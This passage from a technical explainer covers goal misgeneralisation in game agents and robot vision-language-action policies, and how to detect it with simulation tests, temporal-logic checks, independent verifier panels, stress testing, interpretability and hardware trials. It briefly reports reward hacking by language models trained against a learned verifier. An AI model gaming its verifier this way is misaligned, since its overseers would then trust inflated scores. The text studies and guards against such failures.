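Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute the poor results in Keys and Chests to this kind of bias. With the substitute estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in that game. Editing scenes seems to have made the problem worse, because ACCEL also used the bad estimates to choose which edited scenes to keep. With exact regret, ACCEL learned the intended goal in all three games, even when only one scene in 100,000 was distinguishing.

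In those tests, the edits could not turn an ordinary scene into a distinguishing one. With such edits allowed, ACCEL could prevent the failure even if the original mix had no distinguishing scenes. For the cart, this would mean letting the program move the lamp and the dock separately. The designers would have to make the lamp a separate, movable object, but they would not need to suspect it in advance.

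A language model may help identify what to move. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, showed GPT-4 Turbo runs from the maze with cheese near the corner. In 80% of queries, its output stated that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. They then had it compare runs from mazes with the cheese in random places, trained a reward model on its preferences, and finished training the mouse in the original mazes with that reward. This improved results for seven of the ten sizes of cheese region they tested. The new reward didn't help when the cheese was always in exactly the same place, presumably because every training maze still rewarded going to the corner.

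### Asking for help in an unfamiliar scene

No simulator will contain every scene a machine meets, so another approach is to have the policy stop and ask for help when something looks unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one policy with the coin always at the end of each level, and a second policy, the expert, with the coin in random places. They then ran the first policy on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

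They first had the policy ask when its choice of action showed signs of uncertainty, such as an unusually low probability for its most likely action. All five rules they tried increased the reward, even with very few requests. But the policy rarely asked when it came across the misplaced coin. It mostly asked at the far wall, after it had missed the coin.

Trinh and colleagues then trained an anomaly detector on observations from the original levels. The detector did better, particularly when it used the policy's internal features instead of the game image. However, a policy that asked the expert for help at random moments did about as well as the best detector, and clearly better than the uncertainty rules at the same number of requests. This is probably because random requests often come early enough for the expert to steer the character to the coin.

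The team trained two more methods on the test levels themselves, which wouldn't be possible in practice, to see what good timing would look like. The one that received the game image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received only the first policy's internal features. It asked more often without a coin in view (13.4%) than with one (6.1%), and tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the original policy's features don't represent the coin at all.

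That may be slightly too strong for CoinRun policies in general, since the one trained by Langosco and colleagues collected moved coins more often than it would have if it couldn't see them. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to rely on a policy's own uncertainty as a warning. The cart would probably drive confidently to the moved lamp and hesitate only when it found no charger there. The study also left out the cost of the expert's time, which would matter in a warehouse with hundreds of carts.

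### Robot arms that disregard the instruction

The experiments described so far in this section took place in video games, grids and one simulated 3D world, with no physical machines. The closest evidence from robots concerns *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The VLAs discussed below learned mainly by imitating demonstrations, so they are not direct evidence about reinforcement learning. But correct demonstrations, like a correct reward, can leave the goal ambiguous. If a certain arrangement of objects always appears with the same task, a policy can match the demonstrations either by following the instruction or by doing what people usually do in that scene.

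Sometimes a policy hardly needs the instruction. In *LangForce* (2026), a model that received no instructions in training or testing succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a version that received instructions. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a policy that had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm reached for the bottle's usual place and grasped the air.

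Both kinds of training data exist in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In one part, LIBERO-Object, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so a policy can identify the task from the layout alone. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that on these tasks, when the instruction named a different object in view, a policy called OpenVLA-OFT completed the scene's usual task in 97% to 100% of runs and the requested task in at most 1%. In another part, LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene and only the instruction distinguishes them.

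*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four other policies on both parts, replacing the instruction with a random sentence. In LIBERO-Goal, success fell from about 97% to between 4% and 12%. In LIBERO-Object, the policies still completed the usual task in 49% to 87% of runs. As the theory predicts, policies rely on the instruction much more when the training scenes force them to.

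The same team then kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, both in LIBERO-Object and in six scenes on a physical robot. The table shows which object the arm reached for.

| Setting and policy | Requested object | Scene's usual object |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation, FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
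| Physical robot, π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Physical robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Both policies were skilful even though they had learned the wrong goal. On the physical robot, they completed the task with the usual object in 74.2% and 90.8% of trials. A team that tested them only with the usual instructions would have seen high success rates and no sign of a problem.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the requested object from the network's internal activity, and it was almost always right. This shows that the network had not lost the information. It is weaker evidence of understanding than it may seem, because the classifier used the activity at the positions of the instruction's words, which name the object.

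### Seeing the object and reaching for its old place

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* that policies can fail in the same way for different reasons. They tested six vision-language-action models (VLAs) and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, five models nearly always reached for the requested object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it found the moved object in 42 of 200 runs.

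The researchers then left the objects alone and changed the instruction. Three policies still went where the scene's usual task would take them, so the scene was determining their movement. Two others, and usually π0.5, went to where the newly requested object had stood in training, so they were treating the object's name as a location.

This seems to conflict with the table, in which π0.5 mostly went for the scene's usual object. The difference may be because Jiang and colleagues recorded which object the policy went for, while Zhang and colleagues recorded which place it went to. If the scene's usual object is now where the requested object used to be, the same movement fits both descriptions. The two studies also used different scenes and instructions, so it remains unclear whether their results conflict.

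In π0.5, the instruction can influence the movement by two routes. One passes through the image, where the network connects the object's name to what the camera shows. The other goes directly from the words to the movement. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route separately and counted successful reaches for moved objects, excluding those that the old habits could explain. The normal policy scored 29 out of 200. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. So π0.5 could often locate the moved object, but the direct route pulled the arm back to the old place.

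With the objects in their original places, the arm still reached the right object in 199 of 200 runs when the direct route was blocked. Both routes led to the same place in training, so the demonstrations didn't favour either one.

The researchers used this to correct the policy without retraining it. At each step in computing a movement, they ran the network normally and with each route weakened or blocked. If $v$ is the normal output, and $v_{\text{image}}$ and $v_{\text{direct}}$ are the parts that disappear when the corresponding route is cut, the corrected output is

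$$\tilde{v} = v + 5\,v_{\text{image}} - v_{\text{direct}}.$$

In the LIBERO-Object scenes with moved objects, the correction raised success from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. The policy already had skills it wasn't using. This supports calling the failure goal misgeneralisation, because Shah and colleagues require that the policy be able to do the intended task. However, the correction didn't help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, which the network could not reliably locate by name.

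Fixing one shortcut can leave another in place. *APT* (2026) trains a policy first without language and then with it. This policy followed the instruction in 82% of trials, compared with 62% for π0.5, in the generalisation test where the two differed most. When Zhang and colleagues tested both in simulation, APT reached the requested object more often than π0.5 after the instruction was changed (50.1% of runs, compared with 44.6%), but less often after the object was moved (54.9%, compared with 62.6%).

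New benchmarks make these failures easier to detect. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduces a benchmark that gives robots unfamiliar but feasible tasks in familiar scenes. A robot reaches the right target if its gripper touches the requested object, even if it doesn't finish the task. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 did this in an average of only 17.7% of runs on three of the benchmark's four parts.

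### Is this a goal, or just a shortcut?

Machine-learning researchers say a model has learned a *shortcut* when it relies on a cue that happens to work in training, as when an image classifier recognises cows by the grass behind them. A sceptic could say that the CoinRun policy did the same with the coin's position, and that calling this a "goal" suggests an inner purpose nobody has found. This objection has some force because the policy and its critic favoured different proxies, and distinguishing "go right" from "go to the wall" took a special experiment. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might explain the same behaviour.

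The usual reply is that "goal" here only describes what the policy does, as in the definition by Shah and colleagues. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that the two problems are similar, but say that goal misgeneralisation is about shortcut *reward functions* rather than shortcut policies. The difference shows in new levels, where a policy that had memorised a series of movements would fail because the obstacles had changed, but the CoinRun policy still found its way to the end. We could predict that result from knowing that the policy heads for the end, but not from knowing only that it relies on the coin's position.

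The description also helps predict harm. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting policy's view upside down, it got stuck, which does little harm. When they paired it with the misleading bot, it used all its navigation skills to collect penalties.

The evidence that the policies learned a goal is strong in the games and weaker for the robot arms. The arms in the table were skilful, but the scenes were familiar and only the instruction had changed, so the trials didn't test whether the arms would go for the wrong object under new conditions. Some of the behaviour also looks like a stored movement with small visual corrections. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, π0 reached 42.5% of objects that had moved less than 20 centimetres and none that had moved farther. An arm that kept going for the wrong object from new starting positions and around new obstacles would be much better evidence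 of a wrong goal.

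## Checking in simulation what the policy has learned

A simulator is useful for testing whether a robot arm keeps reaching for the wrong object from new starting positions and around new obstacles. Engineers can move one object, leave everything else unchanged, and easily run the policy a hundred times. It makes sense to start with checks that need only some extra logging and leave specialist work until later.

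### Record an outcome that the reward does not use

The outcome that matters for the warehouse cart is whether its battery charged. The simulator can log this on every run, even if no term of the reward depends on it. The team can then plot this outcome against the return at each checkpoint.

Suppose the cart trains with the half-metre bonus and starts each run two seconds from the dock. Over four checkpoints, its average return might be 3, 9, 31 and 77, while the battery charges in 22%, 81%, 66% and 7% of runs. Because the return keeps rising, the team needs both figures to see that something changed after the second checkpoint. They can then watch runs from the third to find out what.

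The outcome has to come from outside the training process. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes this argument for language models trained with an automatic checker that labels each answer right or wrong. Even a monitor that receives every answer, label, network parameter and gradient can't identify which accepted answers are wrong, because the record would be the same if they were right. Likewise, a log of the cart's observations and rewards is identical whether or not its engineers wanted it to park beside the dock.

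If a team keeps selecting policies by the same outcome measure, that measure becomes less trustworthy, because selection may favour policies that it scores too highly. Luo and colleagues guarded against a similar problem when they multiplied the learned reward by the output of a small success classifier. They trained the classifier on labels from the simulator, fixed it before the reported training runs, and tested the policies on new random seeds.

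The log should include damage and wrong outcomes as well as successes. In the drawer experiments, the success rate rose, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer more often. *RoboPRO* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot arms in cluttered scenes, adds two measures of hazardous contact with the surroundings. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) found that across benchmarks with separate safety checks, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

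Logging the outcome would detect the cart that waits beside its dock, but not the cart that follows the lamp, because that cart's return and charging rate rise together in training. Detecting that problem requires testing the cart in a different scene.

### Separate the cues that went together in training

To design that scene, engineers list everything that was true whenever the cart earned its 10 points. The dock and the lamp were both there, and perhaps the bay was always at the end of an aisle or had yellow lines on the floor. Earlier stages of training may add to the list. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains some agents to pursue one object and then another, and proposes a way to use this history to predict which object they will prefer in new conditions.

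The engineers then build scenes with different combinations of the cues and record where the cart stops. The table gives invented results for 100 runs in each scene.

| Test scene | Stops at the dock | Stops under the lamp | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock and lamp together | 98 | 98 (same place) | 2 |
| Dock and lamp apart | 6 | 90 | 4 |
| Lamp only | No dock in the scene | 93 | 7 |
| Dock only | 62 | No lamp in the scene | 38 |

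The cart does well when the dock and lamp are together. This confirms that the test setup works, but doesn't show whether the cart is looking for the dock or the lamp.

When the lamp and the dock are apart, the policy nearly always chooses the lamp. It docked in 6 of 100 runs, which is consistent with a true docking rate of roughly 3% to 13%, so more runs would hardly change the conclusion.

The lamp-only scene shows that the lamp attracts the cart even without a dock. A low number in that scene would have suggested that the cart needs some combination of the two, such as a lamp with a metal box under it.

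The dock-only scene tests whether the cart can do the intended task. If it had docked in only 3 of these runs, it might be unable to recognise a dock without a lamp. It docked in 62, so it can often do the task, yet it drove to the lamp when it had a choice. This meets the condition Shah and colleagues set for goal misgeneralisation.

For comparison, a cart that had learned to look for the dock would stop at the dock in nearly every run that had one, and would stop under a lone lamp only by chance.

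If the engineers move only the lamp, a cart that remembers the dock's location behaves just like one that recognises the dock, so they should move the dock in half of the "apart" runs and the lamp in the other half. They should also run the cart with neither object present. If it still stops in the empty bay 60 times out of 100, the 62 dockings are mostly due to a habit of going to that place. Removing the lamp also makes the aisle darker, so the cart could fail because its camera images are dim. Replacing the lamp with an even light of the same total brightness would rule that out.

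If each of $k$ cues can be present or absent, there are $2^k$ combinations. Five cues give 32 scenes, or 3,200 runs at 100 runs per scene, which is a small job for a parallel simulator. Listing the cues is harder. The test can't detect reliance on a cue that nobody thought of, or on one that the simulator can't separate from the goal.

Robot benchmarks already vary many features of a scene, but mainly to find out what a policy's skill depends on. *RoboLab* (2026) changes the cameras, object positions, textures and lighting separately. The policies it tested still succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs under different lighting, and new table textures and backgrounds lowered success by less than 5%, but success often required the wrist camera to stay close to its normal position. *RoboPRO* warns that policies with nearly perfect scores in the standard scene can get much worse after modest changes,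 including changes in lighting, so robustness in one benchmark may not carry over to another. Engineers also have to log where the arm went, because a lower success rate doesn't show what the policy was trying to reach.

An instruction is also a cue, and testers can change it without modifying the simulator. When Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026, *Not All Features Are Created Equal*) told the vision-language-action model π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

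### Write the requirement as a formula

People watching hundreds of test runs will miss brief violations. *Signal temporal logic* is a language for writing a requirement, including its timing, so that a program can check every run. For each run, the program computes a number, the *margin*, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. Its size shows how close the run came to the limit.

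Suppose the cart must always stay at least 0.10 metres from any person during a 60-second run. In the formula, $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", and $d_p(t)$ is the distance to the nearest person at time $t$:

$$\varphi_{\text{safe}} = \mathbf{G}_{[0,60]}\left(d_p(t) \ge 0.10\right), \qquad \rho_{\text{safe}} = \min_{t}\left(d_p(t) - 0.10\right).$$

The cart passes a worker who is standing still, and the simulator logs these distances in metres at intervals of a tenth of a second: 0.41, 0.28, 0.17, 0.13, 0.20, 0.32. The smallest is 0.13, so the margin is

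$$\rho_{\text{safe}} = 0.13 - 0.10 = 0.03 \text{ metres}.$$

The run barely passes. The near miss with 10 centimetres to spare, which came first under the cart's reward, would have a margin of zero.

Logging ten times a second may be too coarse for such a small margin. At 1.4 metres a second, the cart moves 0.14 metres between readings. Between readings of 0.17 and 0.13, it could have come as close as

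$$\frac{0.17 + 0.13 - 0.14}{2} = 0.08 \text{ metres},$$

which breaks the rule. Computing the margin at every physics step would settle the matter.

A formula can also state the task. Let $\mathbf{F}$ mean "at some moment", and let $d_c(t)$ be the distance between the cart's plug and the charger. The requirement that the plug comes within 0.02 metres of the charger is

$$\varphi_{\text{task}} = \mathbf{F}_{[0,60]}\left(d_c(t) \le 0.02\right), \qquad \rho_{\text{task}} = \max_{t}\left(0.02 - d_c(t)\right).$$

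If both requirements must hold, the overall margin is the smaller of their two margins. Suppose a cart drives safely to the moved lamp but never gets within 15 metres of the charger, giving it a safety margin of 0.03 and a task margin of −14.98. It fails overall, though it would have passed with only the safety formula.

The survey by Wan and colleagues describes SafeManip, which uses a related logic to check recorded simulator runs of robot arms and reports when each violation happened and how long it lasted. SafeManip reads object positions from the simulator, so using it on a physical robot would require estimating them from sensors. The survey also covers methods that train policies with the margin as the reward. A policy trained this way needs a different check afterwards, because it may have learned to exploit a gap in the formula.

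### Score checkpoints with verifiers the policy never saw

Some requirements, such as that a towel be neatly folded, are hard to write as a formula, so a person or a trained model has to judge the result. Wan and colleagues call anything that scores robot behaviour a *verifier*, and they compare verifiers by availability and credibility. *Availability* is how early and often one can get a score, and how many resources that takes. *Credibility* is how much one can learn about the task from a high score. They sort verifiers into four families by who or what makes the judgement.

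| Source of the judgement | Example | Availability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | RoboArena, where people compare runs without knowing which policy produced them | Slow and costly | Closest to what people want, though raters can be inconsistent |
| Rules and formal methods | LIBERO's success check, which reads the simulator's state | Cheap once the state is known | Strong if the rule fits the task |
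| Trained models | Robometer, which scores each video frame | Cheap, with frequent scores | Depends on how well the model handles new data |
| The policy's or world model's own signals | SAFE, which predicts failure from a policy's internal activity | Almost free | Indirect, because the signal describes the model and not the task |

Their main finding is that credibility falls as availability rises, though this is a judgement from reading the literature, not a measured correlation. Simulation is a partial exception. A simulator has the position of every object, so a rule can be both easy to apply and credible there. On hardware, the same rule would depend on imperfect sensors. Even in simulation, a rule that checks only the final state can miss a glass that the robot knocked over and put back.

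The last family is poorly suited to detecting a wrong goal, as the CoinRun policy's late requests for help suggested. Wan and colleagues note that a policy's own signals show whether a situation resembles those it was trained on, and that a failure that resembles them can still get a high score.

The survey proposes a test for policies trained on a verifier's scores. At each checkpoint, engineers take the runs that the training verifier accepted and give them to a panel of verifiers that played no part in training. They report the share that the panel rejects. They also compare how much the two scores rose between the first and last checkpoints:

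$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{training}}}.$$

If the training verifier's average score rises from 0.40 to 0.90 and the panel's rises from 0.38 to 0.48, the ratio is $0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2$, so only a fifth of the apparent improvement shows up in the panel's score. A negative ratio means that the panel's score fell while the training score rose. Engineers should also report both differences, because the ratio is unstable when the training score has barely changed.

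The clearest results so far come from language models. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, with another language model scoring the answers as the verifier. One verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of its judgements before training. The scores it gave rose sharply during training, while the panel's rose much less and levelled off. A verifier with 92% agreement reduced the problem but did not remove it.

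Wan and colleagues found no equivalent measurement for robots in the literature up to early July 2026. Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments have since come close, but they compared the learned reward with the simulator's record instead of a panel.

Those experiments also show how a panel could fail. Robometer and the larger RoboReward model both gave high scores to runs that opened the wrong drawer. If a team had trained with Robometer and used RoboReward as its panel, the panel would have approved many of the same failures. Choosing verifiers from different families would be safer, for example a simulator rule that checks every run and a person who checks a small sample.

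### Search for failures

Engineers can also have a program look for scenes in which the policy fails, rather than choosing every test scene themselves. *Adaptive stress testing* does this with reinforcement learning. It keeps the trained policy fixed while an adversary learns to control the policy's surroundings.

In the cart's case, the adversary might control how a worker walks and which sensor readings drop out. At each step, it chooses a disturbance $x_t$. The simulator moves everything forward, lets the cart respond, and returns the probability of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. The adversary looks for the most probable sequence that ends in a set of failure states $E$, such as collisions:

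$$\max_{x_1, \dots, x_T} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E.$$

The probabilities matter because almost any machine fails if its surroundings are strange enough. Suppose the cart hits a worker who steps out unusually late, which has a probability of 0.01. It also hits a worker after three sensor dropouts in a row, each with a probability of 0.1. The three dropouts have a combined probability of 0.001, so the search should favour the late step as the more likely failure.

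To make this learnable, the adversary receives a reward of $\ln p(x_t \mid s_t)$ at every step, which is lower for less likely disturbances. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes the usual reward at the end of a run, which is a constant, generally zero, if the run ends in failure, and otherwise a penalty equal to the distance by which the run missed failure. This penalty guides the adversary towards near misses and then collisions.

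The adversary's reward must be designed as carefully as the cart's. The late step reduces the adversary's reward by about 4.6, since $\ln 0.01 \approx -4.6$. If an ordinary run misses the worker by 0.3 metres, the penalty is only 0.3, so the adversary gets a higher reward by never causing a collision. Multiplying the distance by 100 raises that penalty to 30, so causing the collision then gives the higher reward.

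The best-known result comes from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes tests of a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions with other aircraft. In simulated encounters, the search found several categories of near mid-air collision, which the researchers reported to the developers. Comparing ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS, also made the researchers more confident that the new system would be safer, and their work became part of its certification case. For road vehicles, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning discovered likelier failures than an older tree-search method, and did so more efficiently.

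A collision search won't find the lamp problem, because the cart under the lamp hasn't hit anything. The engineers would have to define failure as, say, stopping for ten seconds more than a metre from the dock, and let the adversary move the lamp. They would also have to choose a probability for moving it. If they take the probabilities from the training scenes, where the lamp never moved, the adversary will never move it.

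Other methods map the boundary between success and failure. Suppose the cart stops in time on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8 but not on one with 0.2, and the engineers want to find where the result changes among 17 evenly spaced values. They can test the middle value and repeat in the half where the result changes, which takes four more runs instead of fifteen. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) applies a similar idea in several dimensions to a learned driving controller, and compares the result with a full grid of 1,152 trials. The comparison matters because this kind of search could miss a small pocket of failures between two successful tests.

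*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches for slight changes to an object's shape that make a robot arm fail. The researchers confirmed on real hardware that some of these shapes also defeat policies for grasping and for inserting parts. This is evidence that failures found in simulation can be real. A search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret, because the policy may be sound, or the search may have been too weak or unable to vary whatever would make the policy fail.

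### Looking inside the network

Inspecting the network might reveal a wrong goal even if no one thinks to test a scene that would expose it. The most detailed attempt concerns one of the mouse policies that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese. In training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five region in the top right corner.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, first studied the policy's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances in the maze to predict the outcome was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close by. What the policy pursued depended partly on the maze,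 so describing it as having one wrong goal would be too simple.

They then looked at a layer halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. They identified by eye eleven channels that were active where the cheese was. To test whether the policy used these channels, they replaced the activity in them with activity from other mazes. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

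Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. But moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all eleven channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's position. Removing the cheese signal made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese, but strengthening the signal had no effect.

The most important finding for testing is that the network tracked the cheese even though the mouse often went to the corner. So an engineer who finds the intended goal represented in a network can't conclude that the policy pursues it. The same is true of vision-language-action models. Grant and colleagues could identify the type of instruction with more than 99% accuracy from the internal activity of every language-capable model they tested, but most of the models made little use of the instruction when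 the scene already suggested a task.

In the main experiment, researchers recorded a policy's internal activity during one task and inserted it while the policy was doing another. Over 1,968 episodes with the model π0.5, the resulting movements resembled the recorded task more than the current one 99.6% of the time, excluding moments when the two were too similar to tell apart. The figure was only 52.1% for another model, SmolVLA.

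The researchers repeated this on a physical arm and moved the recorded object 10 to 15 centimetres from its original place. When they inserted the activity, the arm reached for the original place in all 50 trials, which suggests that this part of the network encodes a location more than an object. Without the insertion, the policy went to the object's new place, so the experiment doesn't show that the normal policy ignores where things are. The hardware test covered only one model and one pair of tasks.

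*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) traces where language affects the movements of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The researchers altered an instruction, for example by changing "left" to "right", then restored the original activity in one layer and measured how much closer the output came to the demonstrated movement. Both models reacted strongly to changed directions and empty instructions, but much less to the name of an object that wasn't in the scene. Wulff and Cangelosi point out that the method shows where language influences the action but doesn't show whether the model interprets it correctly. A faster approximation of the method worked well on GR00T N1.7 but was unreliable on π0.5, so engineers can't assume that a tool tested on one model will work on another.

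Inspecting a policy's internals is not close to being a test that could approve or reject it. Such a test would need a known error rate on policies whose goals the tester doesn't know in advance. Mini and colleagues already knew that the cheese and the corner were the candidate goals, and they needed the mouse's behaviour to interpret what they found inside the network. For now, inspection is more useful for suggesting new scenes to test and for explaining failures that other checks have found.

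Policies that people can read directly are an exception. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a policy in the form of a decision tree, a list of simple if-then choices. In a small grid game, the goal and a patch of lava were in the same places throughout training. The researchers could see from the tree that the policy had not learned to look for the goal, and it got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava. A new policy trained with varied positions solved the game and was still readable. A tree that takes thousands of camera pixels as input would be much harder to read.

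### Proving that the machine stays within a safety limit

Tests cover only the runs that somebody has tried. A formal proof can cover every run that satisfies its assumptions. For the cart, let $d$ be the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, $v$ its speed and $\mu$ the floor's friction coefficient, and define

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}.$$

This is the space that would be left after an emergency stop. During full braking, $d$ shrinks at a rate of $v$, and $v$ falls at a rate of $\mu g$, so

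$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v + \frac{v}{\mu g}\,\mu g = 0.$$

A *safety filter* lets the policy drive while $h$ is above zero and takes over with full braking when $h$ reaches zero. From then on $h$ stays at zero, so $d$ can't become negative and the cart can't hit the obstacle. This works for any policy, including a badly trained one. A function used in this way to prove that a machine stays within a safe region is called a *control barrier function*.

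The proof assumes that the obstacle stands still, the brakes act at once, and the distance and friction values are correct. With $\mu = 0.4$ and a speed of 1.85 metres a second, the filter brakes 0.44 metres from a pallet. On the mopped floor, where $\mu$ is 0.2, the cart would hit the pallet at about 1.3 metres a second. The proof would still be mathematically correct, but its friction value would be wrong for that floor.

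More complicated robots need more complicated functions, and engineers sometimes train a neural network to approximate one. Wan and colleagues warn that the guarantee then holds only after a separate check of the network. They describe one method whose published experiments skipped this check and another that provides it. Another approach, *reachability analysis*, computes every position the robot could reach while following a plan, allowing for steering errors, and rejects the plan if any of them overlaps an obstacle. It can reject plans that are safe.

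Even a good proof covers only the property that the engineers wrote down. If that property is avoiding collisions, the cart waiting under the wrong lamp satisfies it, and so would a cart that never moves. The filter would even help the cart reach the wrong lamp safely.

The survey describes PARC, which takes a goal given as a region of space and works backwards to find starting positions and plans that are guaranteed to reach it without a collision. The cart's policy has to recognise its goal in camera images, so a proof would also need a mathematical account of which images show a dock. One method in the survey limits the error of a learned vision system, but only with high probability and only near its training data, where the lamp and the dock were always together.

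## Testing on the physical machine and watching it in use

The cart's braking proof fails on a mopped floor, and simulation won't reveal this if every simulated floor is dry. Trials on the physical machine include whatever engineers left out of the simulator or modeled incorrectly. These trials are slow, so a team can usually run only tens or hundreds and has to plan them carefully.

### Designing the trials

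Before the first run, the team should write down the starting conditions, the number of runs and what counts as a success. For the cart, the conditions would include its position, the battery charge, the lighting, the state of the floor and the position of every pallet. Fixing the number of runs in advance stops people from quitting after a lucky streak.

A team comparing two policies should alternate between them, tossing a coin to decide which goes first in each pair. Suppose the robot docks in 90% of morning runs but only 70% of afternoon runs under either policy, because its battery has weakened by then. Testing one policy in the morning and the other in the afternoon would make two equally good policies appear 20 percentage points apart. If the team alternates throughout the day, both score about 80%.

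The person who judges the runs shouldn't know which policy is controlling the machine. Many outcomes are borderline, such as a plug that touches the charger but doesn't lock, and someone who spent a month working on the new policy may judge its runs more leniently.

The results should also include a separate count for each kind of failure. Luo and colleagues were able to show that the Franka arm was opening the wrong drawer more often because they counted those runs separately from other failures. For the cart, the counts might cover collisions, stops at the wrong place, stops for no clear reason, and runs that a person had to interrupt.

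In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models on four kinds of robot and sorted failures by the first requirement the robot missed. When the task was to close a laptop, a policy called G0.5 touched the lid and began to lower it in all 25 trials, but got it halfway down only once. MolmoAct2 got the lid nearly closed in 24 trials and fully closed in seven. The success rates, 0% and 28%, don't show that G0.5 usually stalled near the start and MolmoAct2 near the end.

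Operators in that study could stop any run that risked causing damage, and a stopped run counted as a failure. They ended one policy's microwave trials after nine attempts. Nguyen and colleagues scored the remaining 16 as zero and flagged this in their results. This matters because a harmless policy that never touches the microwave would also have a success rate of 0%.

### What a clean record proves

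Suppose the cart completes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the true failure rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
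| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Forty clean trials are therefore compatible with a cart that fails on one trip in 14. To show a failure rate below 1%, the team needs about 300 trials if none fails and about 470 if one does. If the designers want no more than one crash in 10,000 trips, they need about 30,000 clean trials, which would take 1,000 hours of driving at two minutes each.

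Published error bars can understate this uncertainty. *RoboColosseum* reports that the policy π0.5 put a mug on a coaster in all 25 trials, a success rate of 100% with a standard error of zero. The standard formula gives zero whenever every trial has the same result, but the true success rate could still be as low as 89%.

Comparing policies also takes many trials. Suppose policies A and B each attempt the same 40 starting conditions. Both succeed in 20 and both fail in 8, so only the other 12 help show which policy is better. A alone succeeds in nine of those, and B alone in three. If the policies were equally good, each of the 12 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. The team can't yet be confident that A is better.

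A wrong goal can be even harder to find if it shows only in rare scenes. Suppose the lamp and the dock are apart in one warehouse scene out of 200, and the cart always drives to the lamp when they are. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%, and 300 random trials would have a 22% chance of missing the problem. If the team moves the lamp away from the dock on purpose, ten trials would almost certainly expose it. The scenes that separated the goals in simulation should therefore be among the first that engineers set up on hardware.

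The limits in the table apply only to conditions like those in the trials. If the lamp hangs over the dock in every trial, even 30,000 runs without a failure don't test what happens when someone moves it.

### Blind comparisons at many sites

A policy that follows written instructions could be given any number of tasks, but one laboratory can set up only a few. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread the testing across seven institutions with the same type of robot arm.

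An evaluator asks a central server for two policies and receives only their network addresses, so the evaluator doesn't know which policies they are. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction, and runs both policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice. The next comparison can use a completely different scene.

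A ranking method then combines these choices. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, each policy has an ability $\theta$, and the probability that A beats B is

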